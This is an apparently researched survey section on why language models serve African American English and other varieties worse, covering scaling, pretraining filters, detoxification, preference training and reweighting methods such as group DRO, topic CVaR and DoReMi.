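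Scale did narrow some other gaps. For models trained on the CommonPile, the gap between humanities and science questions on MMLU fell from 29% at the smallest budget to less than 5% at the largest. Other subjects and corpora showed the same pattern, although with DCLM Baseline the humanities were still 12% behind. The results for academic subjects do not hold for regional varieties of English, so whether scale helps a group catch up depends on the kind of text.

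### More parameters or more tokens

Held and colleagues increased the number of parameters and training tokens together in their main experiment, and also varied each separately. When they increased model size with the token count fixed, the gaps between regions shifted much as they had in the main experiment. When they gave a 40-million-parameter model more tokens, its loss fell in every region but the gaps hardly changed. The shifts therefore seem to come from model size.

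The paper gives two different token budgets for the test of model size. The text states 10 billion tokens, and the caption of the corresponding figure states about 500 million. A standard estimate of training compute can help to decide between them:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The models in this test range from about 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Training them on 10 billion tokens would take between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, well within the range of the main experiment. Training them on 500 million tokens would take between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10¹⁸, so many of them would fall below that experiment's smallest budget, and the largest would have only half a token per parameter. The 10 billion tokens given in the text are therefore much more likely to be right than the 500 million in the caption. If the caption were right, the test would mostly describe models trained on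 far too little text for their size.

The result on tokens is less general than the result on model size, because it comes from a single model with only 40 million parameters. In the worked example of Rolf and colleagues' law, ten times as much data at the same shares cut the gap from 0.42 to 0.13. The law allows nearly constant gaps only if most of the remaining improvement comes from the shared term. More likely, the model is too small to hold much region-specific vocabulary, however often it appears. A larger model might make better use of the extra tokens.

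Competition for capacity could also explain why some gaps widen with size. A larger model may use its extra parameters first to learn patterns common in countries with many people online, and only later to learn those specific to Nigerian or Sri Lankan English. If so, the gaps might narrow again once models are large enough to learn those patterns too. Held and colleagues covered only a hundredfold range of compute, so their results cannot confirm or rule this out.

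### How far the regional results apply

The models were small. By the same estimate of training compute, 10²⁰ operations are enough to train a model with 1 billion parameters on about 17 billion tokens, while the largest Gopher model had 280 billion parameters. Extending the trends to models of that size or larger assumes that they stay constant far beyond the range anyone measured. The Gopher result is some evidence against rapid narrowing at larger sizes, but it concerns a different variety of English and a different kind of text. Its chart could also have hidden slow changes like those that Held and colleagues found. The largest Gopher model has about 6,400 times as many parameters as the smallest, so at 0.9 points per tenfold increase, a gap would widen by only 3.4 points between them.

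The test texts probably understate how much people's English differs. The corpus includes only speakers with at least a high-school education, and Held and colleagues used only the written part because no spoken part was available for the United States. Educated people's writing varies less than most people's speech. At a loss of 0.9 bits per byte, a 5% gap is 0.045 bits per byte, less than a tenth of the gap that HELM found between AAE and white-aligned tweets. Held and colleagues also caution that researchers know little about how loss differences of this size affect a model's usefulness.

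None of these models had any post-training, the further training that turns a next-word predictor into an assistant. Yang tested Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 mini, including some with post-training, on a modified version of the reasoning problems that AAE speakers had rewritten for an earlier benchmark. Every model family and size was less accurate on the AAE versions. With about 300 problems per condition, a score of 80% has a standard error of more than two percentage points, so it is easier to detect a consistent gap across models than to tell whether the gap shrinks as models grow.

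Yang also tested whether tokenization caused the accuracy gap, because every tokenizer in the study split AAE into more pieces per word than standard English. Nine assistant models received the same problems one character at a time. If the splitting were the main cause, the gap should have narrowed. It narrowed in four models and widened in five, which suggests that the cause lies in what the models learned in training. However, all the models had trained on ordinary tokens, so the test does not show what would happen if a model trained on characters from the start.

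Post-training could change the gap. Developers often steer an assistant towards answers that a reward model scores highly. Yang found that reward models scored individual words used only in AAE higher than words used only in standard English, but penalised dialect when scoring whole passages of reasoning. The size of the penalty varied with the task and the model.

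## How data filtering and detoxification widen the gap

The group shares in a scaling law are shares of the text that a model finally trains on, which is a small selection of what people write. Developers usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discard most of it with automatic filters. They then post-train the model to be more helpful and less offensive. Many of these steps remove AAE at a higher rate than other English or make the model worse at predicting AAE.

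### AAE in pretraining data

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, estimated how much AAE 12 open pretraining corpora contain. They ran the classifier from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* on each corpus, or on a 250-gigabyte sample of the largest ones. They counted a document as AAE if AAE was the most probable of the classifier's four categories.

| Corpus | Documents classified as AAE |
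|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (little filtering) | 0.18% |
| C4 without its word blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| RedPajama-v1 | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational pages only) | 0.0009% |

By comparison, Deas and colleagues estimate that about 10% of Americans speak AAE. We should expect a lower share in written text, because many AAE speakers write in standard English much of the time, but the AAE shares are still very small.

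The classifier also makes many mistakes. Three native AAE speakers read 1,054 of the documents it flagged in C4. They found features of AAE in 45% of the documents it gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Weighted by the number of documents at each level, the overall share is about 42%. Many of the false alarms were lists of rappers, because names such as "Lil Wayne" resemble AAE spellings. In other corpora, the classifier flagged computer code. The true shares of AAE may therefore be even lower, although the classifier also misses AAE inside documents that are mostly in standard English.

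### What the filters remove

A filter changes a group's share of the data by a simple rule:

share after = share before × (fraction of the group's text kept ÷ fraction of all text kept)

The creators of C4 deleted every page containing a word from a blocklist that someone had compiled to keep offensive words out of search suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that this removed 42% of AAE documents and 32% of documents in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. Since the blocklist removed about 8% of all documents, the AAE share fell from 0.11% to 0.07% (0.11% × 0.58 ÷ 0.92). Even without the blocklist, only about one document in 900 would have been in AAE, so most of the scarcity must come from what the web archive contains and from C4's other cleaning rules.

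Much of the deleted text was harmless. Only 31% of a sample of deleted documents fell into mostly sexual clusters, and other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics.

Filters that select for quality can remove far more African American English (AAE) than other text. FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a classifier selected after being trained on a language model's ratings of educational value. AAE's share of FineWeb-Edu is about a thirtieth of its share of FineWeb.

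Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automatic filters. They took 235,490 web documents with an AAE probability of at least 0.8 and as many in White Mainstream English, their term for the variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAE documents lower scores on average, so those filters would be more likely to discard them. The thirteen included language filters, which are meant to keep English pages, as well as toxicity and quality filters.

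The researchers selected documents in the range where the annotators had found the fewest genuine examples of AAE in C4, so the result may partly reflect how filters treat song lists and search keywords. That could also explain why two of the three filters that did not score AAE lower had Wikipedia among their reference texts, even though Ziems and colleagues expect a filter that uses Wikipedia as its standard of quality to preserve mainly Standard American English. Lists of artists and albums may look more like Wikipedia than ordinary web pages do.

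Filters also affect how often the data mentions different groups. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to web pages that named people. C4's blocklist removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. A quality filter instead removed more of the sentences naming Western men (45%) than Western women (33%). Outsiders can seldom run such checks on a commercial model's training data, because most of the develop  reports surveyed in the paper did not include enough detail to reproduce the filtering.

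### How a classifier comes to reject another variety

A typical quality filter is a classifier trained to distinguish reference texts, such as encyclopedia articles, from ordinary web pages. It keeps the pages that most resemble the reference texts. Suppose that "finna" occurs once per million words on the web and once per ten million in the reference texts. In a simple classifier that treats each word as separate evidence, each use of "finna" divides the odds that a page is rated "high quality" by ten. Two uses lower the odds from 1:1 to 1:100, and the effect is the same whether the page contains a recipe or an insult.

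A classifier can learn to treat any surface difference between its two sets of training texts as a sign of quality. In one experiment in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), the reference texts happened to be shorter than the web pages, so the classifier learned to rate shorter texts higher.

Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that people have labelled, so they also learn the labellers' mistakes. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two sources of error. Labellers who don't know AAE often mistake it for offensive language, and many genuinely toxic comments are attacks on minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" become associated with toxicity. If labellers wrongly mark 20% of harmless AAE comments as toxic, a classifier that reproduces their labels perfectly will do the same. Testing the classifier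 on labels from the same people would not reveal the problem, and collecting more of their labels would not fix it.

### Training on filtered text

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and on three filtered versions of it. They used Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, to choose which documents to remove, keeping 85%, 57% and 22% of them in the three versions.

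The model trained on all of C4 already had a loss of 5.53 nats per token on AAE tweets, compared with 4.77 on white-aligned tweets. Filtering raised the loss on both, but more on AAE tweets. The researchers saw no sign of overfitting on the smaller datasets, so the change in content is a more likely cause than the reduction in size.

Profanity may explain some of this effect. With the strictest filter, loss on held-out web documents rose by 0.17 for those Perspective rated least toxic and by 0.90 for those it rated most toxic. Perspective also rated AAE tweets as toxic more often than white-aligned ones. Some of those tweets contain swearing and others are harmless. The loss figures do not separate the two, so a fairer test would use only harmless text.

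### Detoxifying a trained model

Xu and colleagues ran such a test, which is the first clear measurement of how detoxification after pretraining affects different groups' text. They applied four methods to GPT-2 medium, using a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity:

- Domain-adaptive pretraining continues the model's training on nontoxic comments.
- PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes.
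- GeDi combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on nontoxic text.
- Output filtering generates ten continuations and returns the one that a classifier rates least toxic.

The test texts were nontoxic tweets in white-aligned English, AAE versions of the same tweets, and 1,000 other nontoxic tweets that mentioned minority identities. The perplexity comparison covers only the other three methods, because output filtering leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. All three raised perplexity on all the tweets, but disproportionately on the AAE tweets and those mentioning minorities. PPLM, for example, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets mentioning minorities, which are increases in loss of 0.74 and 1.46 nats per token. The tweets mentioning minorities could have been written by anyone, so the AAE comparison, which uses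 two versions of each tweet, is better evidence about dialect.

Stronger detoxification widened the gap. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE tweets as on their white-aligned versions. As Xu and colleagues increased the strength of GeDi, the ratio rose to almost 400. The difference in loss therefore grew from about 1.1 to 6.0 nats per token, enough to make the model's predictions of AAE nearly useless.

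Xu and colleagues caution that the detoxification methods were trained on comments but tested on tweets, so part of the rise in perplexity probably comes from the change of medium. Comparing AAE tweets with white-aligned tweets removes some of this problem. But if AAE tweets differ more from the comments than white-aligned tweets do, the change of medium would also raise perplexity more on AAE, and stronger detoxification would amplify that difference too.

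Crowdworkers also noticed the damage when they compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from the original GPT-2, using 50 AAE prompts and 50 white-aligned ones. The detoxified models lost more quality on the AAE prompts, especially in staying on topic. Output filtering did worse on AAE prompts too, although it had not changed the model's perplexity.

Welbl and colleagues show why perplexity can miss this kind of harm. An output filter that lets every text through with probability at least ε can raise the loss per token on an n-token text by at most ln(1/ε) ÷ n. For example, a filter that blocked 90% of a model's AAE outputs and nothing else would raise the loss on a 100-token AAE text by at most 0.023 per token. A large increase in loss is evidence of harm, but a small increase does not rule it out.

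### Current post-training

Developers now rely less on these methods and more on preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. The gap exists before this stage. Yang found that nine recent base models had an average loss 0.56 nats per token higher on AAE versions of reasoning problems than on the standard versions.

In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of post-training on ten series of open models whose developers had released a version after every stage. They gave the models the same requests in several varieties of English and scored how far the replies matched the user's variety, from 0 (no matching) to 1 (replies differ between varieties as much as the requests do). For British spelling, the score of one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2-7B, fell from 0.17 before post-training to 0.06 after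 preference training. For AAE, it fell from only 0.02 to about zero. Post-training therefore made replies more standard in both cases, though the model had hardly matched AAE to begin with.

Kou and colleagues wrote pairs of replies that differed only in dialect features and measured how preference training changed each reply's probability. After adjusting for how likely the replies were before training, they found that in all ten series the training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The average difference was 0.02 nats per token, far smaller than the effects of GeDi. The evidence is also weaker than the agreement across all ten series suggests, because the researchers chose this analysis after registering their plans, and the analysis they had registered gave a clear result for only two series. Both analyses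 concern the dialect of the model's replies, so they do not show whether preference training made the models worse at understanding AAE.

Some preference training uses reward models in place of human judges. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of these models on prompts that each had a better and a worse reply, first in standard English and then after a program had converted the prompts and replies to AAE. On average, the models picked the better reply four percentage points less often in AAE, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model gave a reply containing a phone's code the lower score when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but the higher score when it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

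All 17 reward models also scored standard replies above AAE replies, even when the prompt was in AAE. But the conversion program produced the AAE replies, and AAE speakers had rated the naturalness of text from one of its components at only 3 out of 5, so awkward wording could account for part of the penalty. On pairs of human-written texts, six models favoured standard English, nine favoured AAE and two showed no significant difference. These texts were mostly tweets without prompts, unlike what reward models normally score, but the result casts doubt on whether reward models penalise AAE in general.

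Yang tested ten reward models on questions that differed only in dialect. Scores were higher for standard English on algorithm problems and for AAE on logic and planning problems, but all the differences were small. A constant penalty for AAE questions would do little harm in training, because reward models are used to compare replies to the same question. The drop in accuracy that Mire and colleagues measured is more worrying, because it can change which reply scores higher.

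### The case for filtering

Filtering does reduce offensive output, including for people who write in AAE. When Welbl and colleagues prompted their models with AAE tweets, human raters gave the continuations an average toxicity of 0.11 for the unfiltered model and 0.02 for the most heavily filtered one. For white-aligned tweets, the scores were 0.10 and 0.04. With 100 samples per condition, these results are too imprecise to show which dialect benefited more, but they do not suggest that AAE users missed the benefit.

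Filtering also saves computation. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on 670 million tokens of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on four of the five filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered text. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered training could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ operations. A model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 70 passes over the pool to use that much computation, so filtering is likely to remain worthwhile for some time.

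That conclusion is about average test loss on educational pages, synthetic text and C4, from which the blocklist had already removed much of the AAE. A group that loses most of its text to a filter might benefit from unfiltered data at a much smaller budget, but Mohri and colleagues did not measure loss by group.

Developers can also filter less before pretraining and reduce toxicity afterward. Meta did no additional filtering of this kind for its Llama 2 models, partly to avoid what *Llama 2* (2023) calls "accidental demographic erasure". This protects a group's share of the pretraining data but leaves more toxicity to correct in post-training, and Xu and colleagues show that such correction can also harm a group.

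### More text or more faithful text

Weaker filters would leave more AAE in the data, but much of it would be a poor guide to how AAE speakers write. Annotators working with Deas and colleagues found AAE features in some C4 documents and judged that 51% of these were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were marketing copy, such as "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12% of the C4 documents flagged as AAE shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, which are a real but unusual use of AAE.

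The annotators also rated 24.5% of the texts in C4 as stereotyping or harmful, and 28.9% as inappropriate for a model to generate. Without the blocklist, the figures were 40.7% and 48.1%. The blocklist therefore cut the amount of AAE but also removed much of what the annotators objected to. However, these ratings are very subjective, and the annotators agreed on stereotyping no more than chance would predict.

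Imitations of AAE should count for less than text by AAE speakers in Rolf and colleagues' scaling law, because they come from a different distribution. Finding better sources of AAE may therefore help more than weakening the filters. Eleven of the 16 filters scored transcripts of interviews with AAE speakers higher than tweets or lyrics, so many filters would probably keep such text if developers had it, but little of it is on the web.

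In post-training too, more dialect data can be a poor substitute for more accurate data. Kou and colleagues examined two preference datasets and found recognisable dialect in fewer than 1% of the prompts. They added pairs of replies that rewarded AAE or Singlish over standard English, but saw no effect on features outside the added data until these pairs made up a third of the total. The model then also began to use dialect with people who wrote in standard English, and its Singlish replies contained up to nine times as many of the trained features as the users' own messages. Pairs that also penalised using more dialect than the user did made the model match users better, with no detectable increase in dialect for users of standard English.

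## Reweighting training towards the worst-served group

When developers cannot collect more of a group's text, they can give the group's existing text more weight in training. Reweighting does this without giving the finished model any information about the writer. Some methods need a group label on every training text, while others infer topics from the words or need only a guess at the size of the smallest group.

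### With a group label on every text

Importance weighting replaces each group's share in the pooled loss with a target share that the developer chooses:

weighted loss = t₁L₁ + t₂L₂ + … + tₖLₖ

Here L₁ is the model's average loss on the first group's text and t₁ is that group's target share. If a group wrote 10% of the text and has a target of 50%, each of its texts gets a weight of 5 (0.5 ÷ 0.1), and each text from the other 90% gets a weight of 0.56 (0.5 ÷ 0.9).

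Group DRO has no fixed targets. It minimises the loss of whichever group the model predicts worst:

worst-group loss = the largest of L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave an algorithm for reweighting the training of large neural networks towards the worst-served group. At each step, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by exp(step size × the group's loss) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the model, multiplying each group's gradient by its weight. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 2 and 4. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.45 and 0.55 after one step, and 0.40 and 0.60 after two if the losses stay the same. The extra calculations add less than 5% to the training time.

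A variation on the earlier "soda" example shows how the two methods can differ. Group A still wrote 90% of the text and continues "a can of" with "soda" 90% of the time. Group B now uses "soda" 40% of the time and "pop" 60%, so its choice is harder to predict. The lowest possible loss is 0.33 nats for A and 0.67 for B. A group's shortfall is the model's loss on that group minus the group's lowest possible loss.

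| Training objective | Probability of "soda" | Loss on A | Loss on B | Shortfall on A | Shortfall on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.85 | 0.34 | 1.20 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| Importance weighting, equal targets | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Group DRO | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Group DRO on the shortfall | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Group DRO gives B almost the best possible predictions but leaves A's much worse than they could be. B's loss would be high under any model, and group DRO counts all of it, including the part no model could remove. Subtracting each group's lowest possible loss before applying group DRO leaves both groups equally far above their own minimum. Fixed weights of 20% for A and 80% for B would give the same answer as ordinary group DRO, but a developer would have to solve the DRO problem to find them. Sagawa and colleagues show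 that such weights may not exist for neural networks.

They compared the methods on three classification tasks in which a misleading clue works for most examples. The first was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where most waterbirds appear against water. The second was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom were blond men. The third was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" often signal a contradiction. The table gives accuracy on the worst-served group, with average accuracy in brackets.

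| Task | Smallest group in training | Average loss | Equal weighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 56 of 4,795 | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| Hair colour | 1,387 of 162,770 | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| Sentence pairs | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Equal weighting failed on the sentence pairs, apparently because it overemphasized the rare group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

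These gains required regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly. A model that has memorised its training examples has almost no loss on any group, so group DRO has nothing left to correct. In the hair colour task, ordinary training and group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group with the usual settings. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, ordinary training fell to 37.8% and group DRO rose to 86.7%.

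Language models are less prone to this problem in pretraining, because nobody can predict most text perfectly and the training loss stays well above its minimum. The problem could return if developers repeat a small group's text so often that the model memorises it.

The results may also overstate how well group DRO would reduce dialect gaps, because a model can be right for every group by relying on the bird and ignoring the background. In the "soda" example, a model that cannot tell the groups apart has to trade performance on one group for performance on the other.

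### With topics inferred from the text

Topic CVaR can be used when the text has no group labels, because it forms its own groups by topic. Oren and colleagues named it after conditional value at risk, a measure of the average loss in the worst cases. The developer chooses a fraction α and trains the model for low loss on any mixture of topics that could make up at least that fraction of the training text.

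The method first clusters sentences into ten topics. An algorithm called latent Dirichlet allocation finds the topics by grouping words that tend to occur together, and each sentence goes to the topic that best accounts for its words. Oren and colleagues then train a bigram model for each topic, which predicts each word from the one before it. They use the bigram model's average loss to estimate how hard the topic is and subtract this baseline from the main model's loss, so that a topic counts as badly served only if the main model does poorly on it relative to its difficulty. Only the differences between topics matter, so the result doesn't change if all the baselines are too high or too low by the same amount.

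During training, the method repeatedly picks out the worst topics. A topic's weight cannot exceed its share divided by α. The paper gives an example with α = 0.2 and three topics, with losses of 40, 30 and 60 and shares of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1. (The shares add up to 1.1, but the weights would be the same with 0.7 in place of 0.8.)

| Topic | Loss | Share | Maximum weight | Weight received | Multiplier for each sentence |
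|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 30 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

Topic C has the highest loss, so it receives the maximum weight of 0.5. Topic A has the next highest and takes the remaining 0.5, which leaves nothing for B. The method then updates the model after multiplying the gradient from each sentence by its topic's weight divided by the topic's share. A sentence from C therefore counts five times, and a sentence from B doesn't count at all. Oren and colleagues set a minimum multiplier of 0.1 in their experiments, never used an α below 0.2, and gave recent losses more influence than old ones, because training was otherwise unstable.

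With restaurant reviews at 10% of the training text, topic CVaR lowered perplexity by 5.5 points, reversing about half of the rise from 32 to 43. A version that used each sentence's true source instead of inferred topics performed similarly. Topic CVaR also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews, which were similar to the restaurant reviews but absent from the training data.

Both the topics and the baseline were necessary. Without topics, the method gives extra weight to the hardest individual sentences, many of which are hard because they are garbled. Perplexity on reviews then rose above 80 whatever the mixture. Without the baseline, training concentrated almost entirely on news, which is less predictable than reviews, and the model lost much of its advantage on reviews. Choosing the wrong α raised perplexity by 2 to 3 points.

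How much this would help a demographic group depends on the clusters. If the clusters separate food from politics, and people in every group write about both, giving food more weight does little for a group whose text the model predicts badly on every subject. Text with distinctive dialect spellings might form its own cluster, but an algorithm limited to ten topics will probably separate text by subject first.

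### With no labels at all

Hashimoto and colleagues dropped the groups altogether and gave more weight to whichever examples have high loss. Their method minimises the average of

(loss − η)², counting any loss below η as zero

where η is a threshold. With η = 2, examples with losses of 1, 3 and 5 contribute 0, 1 and 9 to this average. Their gradients have relative weights of 0, 1 and 3, so the model ignores examples it already predicts well and learns most from those it predicts worst.

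The method comes from a guarantee about unknown groups. Suppose that every group makes up at least a fraction α of the population. The text of any one group can then be at most 1/α times as concentrated on particular examples as the population's text is. Hashimoto and colleagues measure how far a group's distribution is from the population's by the chi-square divergence, which is the average over the population of

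(probability in the group ÷ probability in the population − 1)²

Every group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data lies within a divergence of (1/α − 1)² from the overall data distribution. Training that keeps the loss low on every distribution within that distance therefore also keeps it low on each of these groups, even if nobody knows which examples belong to which group.

The formula gives a larger distance than the guarantee needs. For a group with a 10% share, it gives 81, but a tighter calculation shows that such a group can never be further away than 1/α − 1, or 9. A distance of 81 therefore also protects groups with shares just above 1%. The larger the distance, the more training has to account for populations that do not exist. In practice, developers can treat η as a setting to tune.

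DRO works best when everyone in a group has a similar loss. In one example, 90% of people have the value −1 and 10% have the value 1, and the model has to choose one number close to everyone's value. Minimising the average distance gives −1, the majority's value. DRO gives a number close to 0, which is almost equally far from both groups. DRO works worst when a group with low average loss contains a few examples with very high loss, because those examples get the extra weight.

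### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues designed their method to counter the feedback loop described earlier, in which badly served users leave and retraining then favours those who remain. Their model of the loop has one equation for each group:

users next round = current users × fraction who stay + new users

The fraction of a group's users who stay falls as the group's loss rises. In the simplest example, the product estimates a single number. Half the users have the value 1, half have −1, and each user's loss is the squared distance between their value and the estimate. The estimate that minimises average loss is the mean, 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. The fraction who stay is exp(−loss), so about 37% of users stay.

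This balance looks fair but does not last. Suppose that, by chance, 1,020 users have the value 1 and 980 have −1, and that 632 new users join each group in every round. The mean moves to 0.02, so the loss falls to 0.96 for the larger group and rises to 1.04 for the smaller one. About 390 users stay in the larger group and 346 in the smaller. After the new users join, the groups have 1,022 and 978 members. The difference in size grows by about 10% per round at first, and the estimate eventually settles at one group's value.

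Hashimoto and colleagues determine when this happens in general by comparing how strongly the groups' losses respond to a change in their shares with how strongly the flow of users restores the balance. In this example, the imbalance grows because the first figure, 4, exceeds the second, about 3.4. A different pattern of leaving can reverse the result. If the fraction who stay were exp(−2 × loss), only 14% of users would stay when the groups are at the balance point. New users, who join both groups equally, would then make up most of each group, and an imbalance would shrink by about a third per round.

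DRO weakens the loop by limiting how much the smaller group's loss can rise. In the classification example where ordinary retraining eventually lost almost all of one group, retraining with DRO kept accuracy at about 80%. Even when the smaller group was only 1% of the data, its accuracy was 75%.

The loop is most relevant to products trained on data from their own users, such as predictive keyboards. Pretraining text comes mainly from the web, and people do not stop publishing there because a language model works poorly for them.

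### The autocomplete trial

The autocomplete trial by Hashimoto and colleagues appears to be the only test of these methods with people and dialects. The ten systems were bigram models trained on 366,361 tweets, of which 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% were in AAE. Each mixture had one average-loss model and one DRO model. For each system, 50 of the 1,000 crowd workers tried it on AAE tweets and another 50 tried it on standard English tweets. The workers used a mouse to type on an on-screen keyboard that suggested words.

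Afterwards, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions in their own writing. Hashimoto and colleagues counted those who said yes as users who would stay. They interpolated between the five mixtures and simulated how the two groups of users would grow or shrink over repeated rounds of retraining.

For the AAE tweets, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the fraction of workers who would stay from 0.70 to 0.85. For the standard English tweets, both measures fell slightly, by amounts that the paper shows only in a chart. With DRO, workers copying AAE tweets were more satisfied than those copying standard English ones. Their comments suggest that they cared more about help with slang than with common words. Average loss does not capture this preference, because it counts every word equally.

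The results are encouraging but imprecise. With 50 people per system and dialect, a retention rate of 70% has a standard error of about six percentage points. Workers rated how happy they were with the whole task, so the satisfaction score may also reflect the clumsy keyboard or the tweets.

Bigram models also make the conflict between groups unusually strong. They predict each word from only the one before it, so they can barely detect the writer's dialect and end up giving everyone nearly the same suggestions. A modern language model can adapt to the dialect after a sentence or two, so DRO might now produce smaller gains for AAE writers and smaller losses for standard English writers.

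### What other groups lose

For an ideal model that infers the writer's group as it reads, reweighting changes only the initial probability it assigns to each group. Raising a group's share from 10% to 50% lowers the limit on that group's extra loss from 2.3 to 0.7 nats per document and raises the limit for all other writers from 0.1 to 0.7 nats. Over 1,000 tokens, these changes are at most about 0.002 nats per token. Reweighting can therefore make a large difference to long texts only if it changes what the model learns, for example by giving a dialect more of a small model's capacity or more training steps.

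That capacity and training time are taken from other text. Oren and colleagues found that ordinary training did better than topic CVaR on common news sentences. When the training text was all reviews, and so had no minority to protect, topic CVaR with α = 0.2 raised perplexity by about 2 points.

Reweighting can also make groups more equal by making the model worse for one of them. Ionescu (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated 3,000 datasets in which a classifier had to predict an event that affected 7% to 14% of people. Reweighting brought the groups' rates of missed cases closer together, but partly by making the classifier miss more cases in the group where the event was more common. The same could happen with perplexity, so a test of reweighting should report each group's loss before and after, not only the gap between groups.

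### Noise that resembles a minority

A method that uses only the loss cannot distinguish garbled text from unfamiliar dialect, because both have high loss. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that classical robust statistics would discard the outliers their method emphasises, and that an attacker could plant high-loss examples that look like a neglected minority. They also warn against relying on the method for high-stakes decisions such as loans, because the people it treats as a minority may not match any group that has suffered discrimination.

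Group labels reduce the problem, and supplementary experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggest that group DRO can work with imperfect labels. But labels can be very inaccurate for dialects on the web. For example, a classifier flagged lists of rappers in C4 as AAE. Giving the flagged documents ten times their usual weight would do the same for those lists. Lists of names are hard to predict, so group DRO might keep raising the group's weight without making the model better at AAE.

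### Weights and missing data

Even with perfect labels, reweighting adds no new text. Rolf and colleagues also prove that whenever developers weight groups differently to compensate for an unbalanced dataset, a dataset of the same size with a better mix of groups would give the same weighted loss on average, with less random variation. If losses vary equally within each group, the best weights are equal, and developers should make the whole adjustment through their choice of data.

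Suppose a developer wants to weight two groups equally but has 900 texts from one and 100 from the other. The estimate of the equally weighted loss has 2.8 times the variance it would have with 500 texts from each.

Training on so few examples also encourages memorisation. In the bird experiment, a regularised group DRO model was more accurate on its training images than on new ones, by 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group, which had 56 images, and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues partly corrected for this by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples from the group and C is a constant. Small groups then get more weight than they would from their training loss alone. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, although average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Setting C too high improved accuracy for small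 groups but reduced it for large ones.

The amounts are more extreme in pretraining. Documents flagged as AAE make up 0.07% of C4. Raising their share to 10% of an equally long training run would mean training on each about 143 times, if they are of average length.

### How developers set mixture weights

Developers already reweight pretraining data, but usually by source. They decide what fraction of the training tokens should come from web pages, books, code and so on, and call each source a domain. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for choosing these fractions. The simplest methods sample every domain equally or in proportion to its size.

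Multilingual models often use a compromise called temperature sampling, which raises each language's share of the text to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. XLM-R and mT5 used T = 3.33. With that setting, if one language has 99% of the text and another has 1%, the smaller one receives 20% of the training. Another method, UniMax, samples languages as equally as it can without repeating any text more than a set number of times. Either method would work for dialects if developers had text labeled by dialect.

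*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) brought DRO to pretraining, using it to set the weights of the data domains automatically. The method first trains a small reference model on the original mixture, then trains a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO. The objective uses the excess loss, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's, so that domains with unpredictable text do not dominate. The method then averages the domain weights over the proxy's training and uses them to sample the data for a much larger model. The two small models had 280 million parameters each and the large one had 8 billion, so finding the weights took 8% as much computation as the final training.

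They tested this on the Pile, a collection of 22 text sources, and the weights changed drastically:

| Source | Original share | DoReMi share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Pile-CC) | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Medical papers (PubMed Central) | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
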